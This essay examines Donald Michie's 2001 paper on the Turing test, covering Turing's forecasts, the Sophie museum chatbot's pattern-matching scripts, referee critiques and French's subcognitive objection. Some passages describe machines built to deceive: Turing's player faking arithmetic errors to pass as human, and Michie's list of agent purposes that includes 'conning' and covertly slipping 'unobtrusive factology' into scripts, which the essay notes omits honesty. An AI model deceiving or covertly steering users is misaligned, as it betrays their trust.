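# Donald Michie's "Return of the Imitation Game" (2001): its chatbot, its forecasts and how they turned out

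## Turing's two predictions and where chatbots stood in 2001

*Return of the Imitation Game* (2001) is a paper by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI), about a game that the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed half a century earlier. In the game, now better known as the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected computers to play it fairly well by about 2000. Just after that date, Michie asked how close programs had come and what they still lacked. Part of his evidence came from Sophie, a conversational program he was building for a Sydney museum.

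Michie (1923–2007) knew Turing from Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, where he worked during the Second World War. Their contact there gave him a lifelong interest in machines that learn, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie*. The mathematician Max Newman recruited him at Bletchley for a mechanised attack on high-level German ciphers. Michie moved to Edinburgh in 1958 to join a department of surgical science, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Donald Michie* (2007), and in the 1960s founded the university's Experimental Programming Unit and its Department of Machine Intelligence. By 2001 he was an adjunct professor at the University of New South Wales.

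Linköping University Electronic Press in Sweden scheduled "Return of the Imitation Game" for 30 August 2001 in its series of electronic articles, and the journal *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* put it through open review that October. The journal invited public questions on a web page before its referees voted to accept or decline a paper, but the page for Michie's paper shows only two anonymous referees' reports, both dated 15 October. One recommended acceptance. The other found the message "clear and convincing" but the results too thin for a journal paper, and wanted another round of review. The journal then published the article in its fifth volume. A manuscript headed "Submitted to Machine Intelligence 18", after a book series that Michie edited, is also online and may differ in places from the printed version.

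### The game and the forecast of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator questions both in writing to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place, so the contest is between a human and a machine. Most later versions use this arrangement.

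Turing's game allows the machine to lie. In his specimen dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621 after about 30 seconds. The correct sum is 105,721. A machine that added instantly and perfectly would give itself away, so one built to win would pause and make mistakes. The human player, who wants the interrogator to identify the players correctly, does best by telling the truth, though adding "I am the woman, don't listen to him!" helps little because the other player can type the same thing.

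Halfway through the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected educated people by then to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

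The storage figure, given in binary digits, comes to about 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer held only about 165,000 digits in 1950, but by 2001 an ordinary desktop machine had far more than Turing's figure. Turing expected the main obstacle to be programming, not hardware. He estimated that at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a machine that could learn and then educating it like a child.

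The 70 per cent figure is part of Turing's prediction, not a pass mark for his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the two, and treats the percentage and the length of the conversation as settings that an experimenter can change. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, a study of programs that impersonate particular individuals, likewise treat the figure as part of a forecast about machines around 2000, not as the criterion. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, takes the criterion from the parlour game itself, so a machine does well if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man who poses as a woman. On that reading, the bar depends on how well men can pose as women. Turing gave no figure for that, so an experimenter would have to measure it.

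### Why Michie thought the forecast lenient

Michie did not consider Turing's 70 per cent figure a demanding target for a machine. His reasoning appears in a joint interview from the end of 2001 in *AI in the UK* (Wheeler and Michie, 2001). If 40 per cent of the judges see through the disguise and the other 60 per cent guess at random, about half of the guessers, or 30 per cent of all judges, will identify the machine correctly by luck. The total is then 70 per cent correct, so a program could fail to fool two judges in five and still do what Turing had predicted.

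The same sum works for any level of detection. If a share *s* of the judges detect the machine and everyone else guesses, the share who answer correctly is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

If the imitation is perfect, *s* is zero and half the judges are right, because they are guessing at random. Setting the expression equal to 0.7 gives *s* = 0.4. A machine therefore needs to win only 30 per cent of its games to meet the forecast, and if it wins 50 per cent, the judges are doing no better than chance.

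Michie's calculation assumes that every judge either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but judges can also be confidently wrong. If nobody guessed, 70 per cent correct would mean that 70 per cent had recognised the machine and 30 per cent had believed it was the person. The forecast is therefore compatible with a detection rate anywhere between 40 and 70 per cent, depending on how the remaining judges make up their minds. The standard is, if anything, more permissive than Michie said.

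Unlike a casual user of a chatbot, the judge in Turing's game knows that one of the two correspondents is a machine and can spend the whole five minutes trying to identify it, while the human player tries to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses this difference in reply to critics who find the test too easy because simple programs have fooled casual users. It adds that a fair trial would need many games, since a few fooled judges are weak evidence of how the average judge would do. Michie's "undemanding" is best read as a comparison with the much harder contest that Turing discussed two years later.

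### The broadcast of 1952

On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion between Turing, Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and broadcast it twice that month. In the discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing described a version of the test in which a jury replaces the single interrogator. The jury judges many times, sometimes dealing with a real man, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Turing did not mention the five-minute limit or the 70 per cent figure.

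Newman then suggested that it would presumably be a long time before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing agreed, and put it at "at least 100 years". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* to rebut what she calls the myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the start of this century. She also notes that the speakers read from a script that all four had revised before the broadcast, Turing most heavily. The figure was therefore unlikely to be a slip of the tongue, although it is plainly a round number.

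Turing's forecast was fifty years in 1950 and at least a hundred in 1952. Michie explained the apparent conflict by saying that Turing had two different contests in mind, which he named in the manuscript. The *weak form* is the five-minute game in which questioners identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time, and Turing's forecast for it fell due in about 2000. The *strong form*, which Michie also called the Turing-Newman test, is the game with no questions barred. Its forecast, counted as a hundred years from the broadcast, falls due after 2050.

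This is a sensible way to reconcile the dates, and it lets a machine succeed at one contest without settling the other. But the line between them is less sharp than the names suggest. Turing allowed any question in 1950 too, and his examples range over sonnets, arithmetic and chess. The weak form limits only the time for questions and sets how often the machine has to succeed. Anyone can check it by counting, but the strong form needs further rules before two people could agree that a machine had passed it, because Newman and Turing never said how long an unrestricted match should last or what share of the jury would count as "any chance".

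### What programs could do by 2001

Two programs had set the pattern for chatbots decades earlier. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, searched the user's sentence for key words and turned it into a question or prompt, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. It had no knowledge of what the words referred to, yet some users thought it understood them. PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built in the early 1970s, imitated a patient with paranoia and adjusted its replies according to stored levels of fear, anger and mistrust.

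Neither ELIZA nor PARRY was an early success at Turing's game. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that Weizenbaum himself objected when others treated ELIZA as a candidate. ELIZA's users also weren't trying to find out whether it was a machine. Psychiatrists did judge PARRY in trials modelled on Turing's game, but its role as a suspicious patient helped it a good deal. Such a patient might well change the subject or take offence, but the same reply would look odd from someone claiming to be an ordinary stranger.

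From 1991 there was also a regular contest, the Loebner Prize, in which judges conversed with programs and human volunteers. That year a program named PC Therapist fooled half of its judges, more than the 30 per cent that Turing's forecast requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this trial and some later ones with similar results were too small to show how an average interrogator would fare. The encyclopedia also reports that, during the contest's first decade, a range of fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed the entrants, and leading researchers regarded the event as an embarrassment.

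Michie judged that no program had come near even the weak form. In the interview with Wheeler, he called current chat "superficial and incoherent" and said that anything approaching Turing's 1950 standard still lay in the future. In *The Turing Test* (2000), a history written for the fiftieth anniversary of Turing's paper, the cognitive scientist Robert French described how attitudes to AI had changed from the optimism of the 1960s to a recognition of the "immense difficulties" that remained.

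The second referee noticed that Michie offered no such measurement for his own program. If Turing's criterion was 70 per cent correct after five minutes, the referee asked on the review page, would the present system meet it? If that was the wrong question, why? The challenge was fair, since the paper takes its title from Turing's game.

In his 2001 abstract, Michie attributes an "unexpected rebirth" of the imitation game to commercial demand. Companies were moving their sales and support onto the web, and some wanted an agent there that customers could talk to in ordinary language. Michie told his interviewers that an online shop that already kept a profile of each customer's tastes now needed "to do more than personalize, namely to humanize".

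Michie's example was NativeMinds, a company that sold customer-service agents for websites and had obtained a patent in 2001. The agents' main job was to answer questions about a client's products, but the company also equipped them to handle about 200 "banter" questions, small talk unrelated to the purchase. The example helped Michie's argument. NativeMinds had no stake in Turing's philosophy but still thought small talk was worth scripting, presumably because customers kept starting it.

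Michie described commercial agents of this sort as bluffing their way through a session. The first referee, whose report is on the review page, thought this unfair. The referee conceded that the impression of talking to a person might well depend on bluff, but said that the information customers received came from somewhat deeper mechanisms and that the paper should distinguish the two. A customer asking about a delivery has no reason to set traps and will tolerate a clumsy joke if the answer that follows is correct, whereas Turing's interrogator can spend all five minutes testing whether the conversation seems human.

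## What Michie argued and what he forecast

Michie took small talk seriously partly because companies with websites wanted it, and partly because he wanted to revive Turing's proposal to build a learning machine and then educate it like a child. He thought nobody could educate a machine that couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

### The child machine

Turing (1950) traced an adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its experience outside education. Programming an adult mind directly would be slow, so he proposed programming something like a child's mind and teaching it the rest. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how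 well it learned, change the design and try again. Evolution works in a similar way, but an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next change instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance.

Rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. A teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. In Turing's example, a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher therefore also needs what he called "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil have some way to communicate in both directions. Teaching could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or the machine could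 be given good sense organs and taught English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing thought people should try both.

Turing divided the work into two parts, the child program and its education. Michie's manuscript describes three stages: accumulating a range of learning tools, integrating them into a "person" who can be taught, and educating that person. Conversation enters at the second stage, where the person must have "sufficient language understanding to be educable, both by example and by precept", a standard the first referee quotes on the paper's review page. This means the person must be able to work out rules from cases and also learn rules that a teacher states.

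Michie credited the American AI pioneer John McCarthy with the idea of putting instruction before independent learning. In the interview by Wheeler and Michie, Michie said that anyone who wants a machine to learn a skill should first see whether they can instruct it in that skill. He added that conventional programming is a miserable way to instruct anything. His example was the robot football league in which teams program Sony's mechanical dogs, a job he called "backbreaking". He was willing to bet that top dog trainers could turn real poodles into competent players within months, because dogs are born ready to learn from examples.

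Michie argued that a machine has to be able to make small talk before anyone can educate it. He reasoned that teachers cannot get far without rapport with their pupil, and that people establish rapport largely by chatting. He used "rapport" to mean the user's feeling of being at ease and in touch with the agent.

Michie's argument is weakest in its claim that teaching a machine requires small talk. Turing had asked only for a two-way channel, and Michie's own examples suggest that a good deal of teaching can happen without conversation. Dog trainers, for instance, build rapport with their dogs without it. Michie also says in the interview that software that derived rules from examples earned the American company Westinghouse more than $10 million a year in refining uranium fuel. That work required no small talk, but it was done by specialists. Michie wanted ordinary people to be able to teach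 and use machines, and he warned that without an access channel they could enjoy using, AI professionals would become "a new priesthood". His argument for small talk is much stronger for ordinary users than for specialists.

### Human level and human type

Michie distinguishes human-level intelligence from human-type intelligence, and discusses the chess computer Deep Blue and HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating some 200 million positions a second, according to French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*. It played at the level of the best humans by a method that no human could use. HAL also plays chess, but its crew can talk to it as they would to a colleague.

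Michie also includes a quip that Turing would have failed the Turing test. The game measures how closely a player resembles an ordinary person, so a brilliant eccentric may do worse than a duller man. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, makes the same point with a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses all fail because they don't fly like seagulls.

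French took this as a reason to look for a better account of intelligence. Michie wanted machines to have human-type intelligence because he expected people to work with them. Turing had hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and Michie replaced "compete" with "cooperate" and added women. The first referee thought this "a bit like trying to steal the show" and would have preferred cooperation as a second goal alongside Turing's. Treating the goals separately seems right, because a machine can surpass people at mathematics without being pleasant to work with, so the two goals call for different tests.

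### What an agent has to simulate

In his abstract, Michie gives a "minimal list" of what a conversational agent must simulate. Its replies must fit the context of the conversation, which he thought mattered more in chat than logic or grammar. It needs a profile (birthplace, age, sex, nationality, job, family, friends and hobbies) and a consistent personality that shows in its likes, pet theories, jokes, superstitions and fears. It must also remember the current conversation and the gist of earlier ones with the same person.

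The agent also needs a purpose beyond chatting. Michie's examples are giving or extracting facts, wooing, selling and "conning". While pursuing its goal, it must be ready to switch to small talk whenever rapport needs repair. He called these two ways of talking goal mode and chat mode.

The list describes behaviour that people expect of one another but omits honesty. An agent with an invented childhood meets the requirement for a profile as long as it never contradicts itself. Michie had at least one purpose of his own for such agents. At the end of the interview, after a gloomy passage on shrinking water supplies and the mobility of capital, he mentions the chance to fill their scripts with as much "unobtrusive factology" on these subjects as possible. He does not discuss whether users would need to know about this.

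Switching between modes is harder than it looks from the list. On the review page, the second referee pointed out that nobody wants a negotiator to start chatting at the "take it or leave it" point, unless it is deliberately playing for time. Returning from chat to business is also an art, and the referee asked how a computer would acquire it.

### Do people think while they talk?

The list rests on a hypothesis about how people converse. On a web page from about 2005, Michie says that people "do not think while they talk" but associate freely to patterns in what they hear. He compares them with grandmasters playing lightning chess, who have about five seconds for each move. Grandmasters have no time to calculate, so they rely on a large memory of patterns, indexed by context, and play the move that comes to mind. A speaker has about as long to frame and deliver a reply.

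In the interview, Michie suggested that people who hold reasoned opinions worked out their justifications beforehand, at leisure, in "countless earlier readings and ruminations", and picked up the usual counter-arguments along the way. In conversation they produce the "canned" result. If so, a program with a big enough cross-indexed stock of responses could do the same. Michie admitted "an apparently profound difference" between chat, which he likened to the mutual grooming of primates, and rational discussion, but he hoped to show that the same simple methods would work for both.

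Michie called this a hunch. The chess comparison shows that skilled people can act well without deliberating, but it does not prove the hunch. A grandmaster has never seen most of the positions that come up in a game and so must recognise what kind of position each one is, and a store of finished replies would not be enough for that. Michie's abstract allows for some novelty, since speakers assemble their stock lines "Lego-like on the fly", but the rules for assembling them might amount to the reasoning that he wanted to do without.

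The argument from time is also weaker for Turing's game than for face-to-face conversation. Players type, and the respondent in Turing's specimen dialogue can pause over an addition that hardly anyone could answer from memory. An interrogator who can ask anything can keep making requests that nobody has prepared for, so stock responses look far more promising for five minutes of chat than for the strong form.

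As a test, Michie planned to build an agent that could hold human-level conversations for short periods. Success would have shown that association and pattern-matching are enough for such conversation, but not that people converse that way. Similarly, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did not show how Kasparov chooses a move.

The first referee had a more technical doubt, about the lack of parsing, the analysis of a sentence into its grammatical parts. Sophie and some commercial systems did not use it, but the referee said that even the developers of those commercial systems admitted they would eventually need some linguistic analysis. Michie's experience had led him to the opposite view, and he told his interviewers that existing approaches based on logic and linguistics "just don't seem to apply" to realistic chat.

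### French's objection

The most serious challenge to the idea of a conversational machine without a body came from French, who argued in 1990 that a machine could pass the Turing test only if it had experienced the world as people do. His evidence was a set of questions he called *subcognitive*, because the answers reveal associations below the level of conscious thought. One asks people to rate "Flugly", from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find it fairly good for the bear and very bad for the star. The word reminds them of "snugly", "cuddly" and "ugly", and a lifetime of hearing English in particular settings determines which association is strongest. Other questions ask people to rate dry leaves as hiding places or grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

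French proposed a procedure for using these questions. Before the game, the interrogator puts fifty to a hundred of them to a sample of people and averages the answers. She then asks both players the same questions and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the average. A programmer could supply some of the associations in advance, but the interrogator could invent a practically unlimited number of words and pairings. French argued that the organisers could not ban such questions as unfair, because ordinary questions about jokes or poetry draw on the same associations. He accepted that someone might in theory build a machine that could fall off a bicycle and taste strawberries, but he didn't expect one in the foreseeable future.

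French and Michie both held that conversation depends more on unconscious association than on logic. Michie hoped that people could write these associations into scripts for a machine, but French thought that a machine could get them only by living in the world.

Michie called French's case "persuasive" in the interview and treated it as a matter for experiment. He said the long-term aim of FREDDY, the Edinburgh robot project of the 1960s and 1970s, had been to find out whether such conjectures were true. The politics of science ended that work early. He now saw a similar enquiry beginning in robot football, and wondered whether the players or their robot coach might one day summarise a match and answer questions about it. The answer, he said, "lies in the mists of the future". This was a reasonable position for a roboticist, but Sophie had no body, and if French was right, no amount of further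 scripting would get an agent like her through the strong form.

Another reply appeared in September 2001. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, set out to show that a computer without a body could find the associations in text. He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often one expression occurred near another. For "Flugly" he searched for words beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear", on pages that also contained a suitable context word such as "glamorous" or "teddy". He divided the number of hits by the number of pages with the noun and context word alone. This gave a proportion *p* for each use of the name, which he converted to a rating from 1 to 10:

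rating = 1 + 9 × (*p* − *p*<sub>min</sub>)/(*p*<sub>max</sub> − *p*<sub>min</sub>),

where *p*<sub>min</sub> and *p*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest of the three proportions. The actress had 1 hit in 12,216 pages, the accountant 4 in 21,682 and the teddy bear 421 in 508,833. After rounding, the ratings were 1, 2 and 10, in the order that French had said most people would choose.

The demonstration was small. Turney turned each question into a search himself, though he allowed himself only one attempt, and he checked the answers with an informal survey instead of a proper sample. The single hit for the actress was a web page about a milk processors' advertising campaign, where "actress" appeared near the word "Fluid". In the smell ratings, the wet bath towel and the hospital corridor each scored 5 only because the searches found nothing and 5 was the default. Even so, he had shown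 that some of what people learn through their bodies leaves traces in what they write, and that a program can pick it up without the scripts or robots that Michie's proposals had relied on.

By 2012 French accepted that huge stores of data would let computers answer many questions about human reactions and feelings that had once been beyond them. He still expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future, because an interrogator could always ask for a small experiment on the body. For example, if you press your palms together with the middle fingers folded down so that their knuckles touch, you cannot separate your ring fingers. Results from recent trials are mixed. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, found that rock climbers could still identify ChatGPT-4 by asking about bodily experience. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural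 Competence in Context*, found that judges who relied on such evidence against a later model in Finnish did no better than chance, though in only 14 exchanges. The judges in both trials made up their own questions, so neither trial tested French's procedure, which uses polled averages.

### The first referee's doubts

The first referee thought that Michie overrated chat. The referee wrote that being able to chat was probably necessary for the strong form but nowhere near sufficient, and that readers might suspect Michie rated it so highly because Sophie could do it. Michie had not claimed that it was sufficient. His list gives the agent a goal beyond chat, and the manuscript cites work by the AI researcher John Laird on other abilities that a human-like agent might need. The referee knew this and wanted Michie to say plainly that Sophie's successors would have to acquire those abilities.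 The referee also thought that making an agent "ever-ready to default to chat-mode" got the priorities backwards. Defaulting to chat may be sensible for a museum guide, but an interrogator who has asked for a sonnet will notice if the agent chats instead of writing one.

The referee also suspected that systems like Sophie could achieve only "illusory or surface rapport", and that real rapport would be much harder. The difference is smaller as Michie uses the word, because if rapport is a feeling in the user, an agent that reliably produces that feeling has achieved it, whatever happens inside the program. That may be enough for a guide or a shop assistant, but it isn't enough for the child machine, because a teacher who feels at ease with a pupil still needs the pupil to learn the lesson.

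The two also disagreed about how far the child machine had come. Michie wrote that the first stage did "not look in too bad shape". He had some grounds for this, since in the interview he lists programs that learned by trial and error, by imitating people and by deriving rules from examples, several of them from his own laboratories. The referee replied that a machine needs a great deal of knowledge before it can acquire more, and doubted that even Doug Lenat thought he was quite ready. Lenat had been leading Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, since 1984. The referee's argument is stronger, because Michie's programs had learned particular tasks that their designers had prepared for them, and a machine that is to be taught many subjects needs broader knowledge to start with.

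The referee doubted that Sophie could be taught, then or soon, and asked whether there were detailed plans for reaching the second stage. Michie posted no answer on the review page. In about 2005 he wrote that the next task was to develop "intelligent editors" that would gradually automate collecting and scripting everyday knowledge. These would save the scriptwriters a great deal of work, but the agent would still learn from their tools rather than from a teacher who talked to it.

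### The forecasts

Michie's forecasts are scattered through the manuscript and the interview, and most are tentative. In Wheeler and Michie he says that it "may prove possible" to "tune" existing chatbots to Turing's 1950 standard, and gives simulating discussion as his aim for "the next few years". He qualifies his list of commercial uses for conversational agents with "if they can be achieved".

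| Forecast | Where Michie made it | When it falls due | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers might tune the chatbots of 2001 to the weak form | Interview | No date | Yes, by counting correct identifications after five minutes |
| Stock responses could simulate even discussion | Interview | "Over the next few years" | Only after someone defines discussion |
| Agents could serve as guides, shop advisers, language coaches, companions and tutors | Interview | No date | Yes for their existence, no for how widely people would use them |
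| Scripts would need many thousands of chat rules | Manuscript | No date | Only for scripted agents, at an agreed standard of conversation |
| The strong form was half-way along a 100-year track | Manuscript | After 2050 | Only after someone fixes the rules of the contest |
| Lay users would come to teach machines | Manuscript | No date | Too vague as it stands |

Two of these forecasts concern methods as well as results. Michie thought that "even today's breed" of chatbot might reach the weak form, so if a different kind of program reached it, that would fulfil Turing's prediction without confirming Michie's. A machine that could argue a case well would support his view of discussion only if it worked by retrieving stock responses.

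Michie's list of commercial uses includes guides to museums and trade shows, advisers for online shops, partners for immigrants practising English, and companions for isolated old people, delivered through web-connected television sets. He also wanted cheap tutors for the unemployed and electronic books with interactive footnotes. One working product is enough to show that a use is possible. He forecast no sales or user numbers, so nobody can say that a use fell short of his expectations.

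The forecast about lay teachers is the hardest to judge. A user who corrects a chatbot is teaching it in some sense, even if the program forgets the correction when the conversation ends. A fairer standard is whether the program keeps what it learns and builds on it, as the child machine would need to, because Michie wanted small talk for the sake of that kind of teaching. The half-way claim is based on the calendar, since 49 of the hundred years from Turing's 1952 broadcast had passed by 2001. It doesn't measure how much of the work had been done.

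## How Sophie worked and what its trials showed

Claude Sammut, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, designed and coded the first prototype of Sophie, according to Michie's web page from about 2005. He and Michie wanted a program that could tell museum visitors about an exhibition and make small talk with them. Sophie ran on Infochat, scripting software that Sammut and Michie had developed from an earlier program, Infobot. Its rules were written in the scripting language PatternScript.

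Sammut also wrote a separate program, ProBot, which kept track of the topic in a different way. The two systems are easy to confuse, partly because Linköping published the papers on them consecutively in its 2001 series, with Sammut's *Managing Context in a Conversational Agent* as number 27 and Michie's paper as number 28.

### From input to reply

Neither system tried to work out the grammar of what the user typed. People in conversation often use short, incomplete or ungrammatical sentences, which listeners understand mainly by knowing what the conversation is about. *Conversational Agents*, UNSW's page on this research, gives this as the reason for using pattern matching. A program with enough knowledge of its subject needs less linguistic analysis, but someone has to write a great many patterns for each subject.

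A script of this kind consists of rules, and each rule pairs some patterns with a response. O'Shea, Bandar and Crockett, in *Towards a New Generation of Conversational Agents Based on Sentence Similarity*, print a simple rule in the Infobot style:

| Part of the rule | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation level | 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Helps decide between rules when several match the same input |
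| First pattern | `*help*`, strength 50 | Matches input that contains "help" |
| Second pattern | "I do not", then a stock list of phrases for understanding, strength 50 | Matches input such as "I do not understand" |
| Response | "How can I help you" | Goes to the user if this rule wins |

The asterisk is a wild card that stands for any run of characters. The program looks for patterns that fit what the user typed, scores each match based partly on the rule's activation level, and sends the response with the highest score. A scriptwriter can give a precise pattern more weight than a vague one by assigning it a higher strength, usually between 10 and 50.

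The matching is crude. The pattern `*help*` matches both "I need help" and "I couldn't help laughing", so the scriptwriter has to foresee the second sentence and write a stronger pattern to catch it.

Sophie's rules could also carry a condition, so that a rule fired only if something else was true. A rule could hold several responses, to be used at random or in order. Random choice makes repetition less obvious, while a fixed order lets the scriptwriter give a different answer the second time a user asks the same question.

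Sophie also stored facts about the user in named variables. If a visitor mentioned coming from Perth, one rule could store the town, and a later rule could use it in a question or as a condition. The program saved these variables and reloaded them when the same person came back. Michie had said that an agent should remember the gist of earlier conversations. The saved variables partly achieved this, but Sophie could retain only the kinds of fact for which a scriptwriter had created a variable.

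### Keeping track of the topic

The meaning of a reply such as "yes" or "not really" depends on the question before it, but a pattern that matches "yes" will match it at any point in the conversation. The program therefore needs a way to favour the rules that suit the current topic.

Infobot used the activation levels for this. When several rules matched, those with higher levels had an advantage. The levels could change during the conversation, so discussing one topic made related rules more likely to fire. AI researchers call this *spreading activation*.

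Scripts became harder to maintain as they grew. Suppose, for illustration, that the program multiplies a pattern's strength by its rule's activation level. A rule at 0.5 with a pattern of strength 50 scores 25. If a scriptwriter adds a rule at 0.6 with a pattern of strength 45, it scores 27, so the program uses the new rule for every input that both patterns match, including inputs that the old rule used to answer well. O'Shea and colleagues write that the scriptwriter has to remember how all the rules rank and predict how each new one will interact with them, and that a single change can mean reassessing the whole script.

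ProBot relied instead on the order in which it tried its rules. Its scriptwriter grouped rules into contexts, one for each topic, and each context could also name a set of "filter" rules and a set of "backup" rules. The program tried the filter rules first, then the context's own rules, and the backup rules only if nothing else had matched. A filter suits input that needs the same treatment whatever the topic, such as a request to stop. A backup can supply a noncommittal remark or change the subject.

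Sammut embedded ProBot in an interpreter for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A scriptwriter could attach Prolog code to a pattern as a constraint, or to a response as an action. ProBot could therefore look something up or change a stored fact while replying.

A fixed order makes a script easier to follow, since a new rule in the context for family life cannot affect the one for steam engines. But a filter with too broad a pattern will catch input meant for every context below it, and if the user changes the subject without warning, the new remark is still checked against the old context first and may be misread.

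Sophie's own software combined activation levels with contexts. In the interview by Wheeler and Michie, Michie says his agents needed "associatively linked activation networks of pattern-fired rules" inside contexts. This suited his theory that people chat by association, but it meant Sophie's scriptwriters still had to tune activation levels.

Nobody had shown that either arrangement worked better than the other. Two anonymous referees raised this on *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*'s review page for *Managing Context in a Conversational Agent*. One thought the context mechanism was so simple that it might fail in a realistic situation, and asked for experiments. The other liked that Sammut described a system in real-world use, but asked how anyone could have confidence in spreading activation without an explicit method of evaluation. The lack of evaluation is a fair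 objection to both designs. A scriptwriter's complaint that activation levels are hard to tune is good evidence about the scriptwriter's job, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the conversation.

### A conversation step by step

Michie's manuscript includes a sample conversation in which Sophie switches between its two modes. It starts in goal mode, talking about the exhibition. The line "Why don't we chat?" then starts chat mode, which makes the rules for small talk available.

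Later the user types "Well, kind of". No pattern in the script fits this, so Sophie goes back to talking about the exhibition. If the user had mentioned a boyfriend or being married, rules written for those answers would have competed to produce the reply, and the chat would have continued on one of those topics.

When a visitor answers "Well, kind of," most people would understand that the truth is a little complicated and ask what the visitor meant. Sophie had no rule for this, so it changed the subject, which a visitor might take for tact or for a guide's wish to get on with the tour.

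In Michie's abstract, an agent switches from its goal to chat when it needs to restore rapport. In the specimen, Sophie does the opposite, turning to the exhibition when its script cannot continue the chat. This is a sensible use of a goal, because a museum guide can always talk about the museum, an option that a program built only for small talk would lack.

The specimen also partly answers the second referee, who asked on the review page for Michie's paper how Sophie organised a dialogue. The referee thought the examples looked like stimulus and response, with one kind of sentence setting off another, but assumed that some "goal" or "direction" must also hold the conversation together. The referee also asked what state the program kept between turns. In outline, the state consists of the current mode and context, the activation levels and the stored facts about the user. The direction comes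 from the exhibition, because the program returns to it when it has no better reply.

The same referee found it hard to connect the chat in the body of the paper with the customer-service program in its appendix, and had asked how a program gets back from chat to business. In the specimen, a scriptwriter decides this in advance. That works for a remark like "Well, kind of" at a museum. In a price negotiation, the right moment to return to business depends on what the other party has just offered, so a rule that fires whenever nothing else matches would be a poor way to choose it.

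The more work has gone into such a script, the less often it lacks a suitable pattern for an input. O'Shea and colleagues later gave 18 inputs to an 18-rule script of this type, which a company had written to advise university students about fees and debt. The script picked the right rule for 8 of them. "I am broke" matched only a bare wild card, which accepts anything, and "I have no finance" matched a pattern that required little more than the word "no".

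This was a small test of somebody else's script, run by researchers who were proposing a replacement. Their method, which compared the meaning of the input with about three sample sentences per rule, got 13 right. They accepted that a scriptwriter could fix the failures by adding the missing patterns, but each rule in the script typically had between 50 and 200 patterns already. Michie expected a convincing agent to need many thousands of rules for chat, and even 2,000 rules with 50 patterns each would come to 100,000 patterns. Sharing stock lists between rules would reduce the typing, but someone would still have to decide where each list belonged.

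### How far Sophie had moved beyond ELIZA

Chatbots had used wild cards and canned replies since ELIZA, and the first referee asked Michie to explain how Sophie differed from ELIZA and PARRY. Weizenbaum had offered ELIZA as an example of how far "very superficial mechanisms" could go towards fooling people. The referee warned that readers who didn't see the details might conclude that Sophie was not much more sophisticated than ELIZA.

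According to the manuscript, Sophie differed from ELIZA mainly in the features surrounding its pattern matching. Sophie had its own subject to talk about, whereas ELIZA mostly turned the user's remarks back into questions. Sophie also kept facts about a user from one visit to the next and had an invented life to draw on, and its scriptwriters could prepare different replies for different topics.

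These improvements are useful in a museum guide, and some would also help in Turing's game, where an interrogator could catch a program that forgets everything by asking "What did I tell you my job was?" But Sophie's central step was still a search for a pattern that fits, and some of its tactics were old. PARRY had also changed the subject when it had no good answer. Sophie is best described as a larger and better organised program of the same kind.

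The first referee had asked for a line between bluff and real work, and the specimen conversation also suggests where to draw it. When Sophie tells a visitor something true about an exhibit, the visitor learns it whether or not the program understands the words, but changing the subject after "Well, kind of" works only if the visitor doesn't realise that the program failed to find a match.

### Seven students and an assistant

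The only ratings of Sophie in the manuscript come from a pilot study by Jean Hayes-Michie. She had worked with Michie on machine learning at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, so she was not an outside evaluator. Seven psychology students each had two seven-minute chats with Sophie, then rated it on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.4 |
| Friendly | 3.3 |
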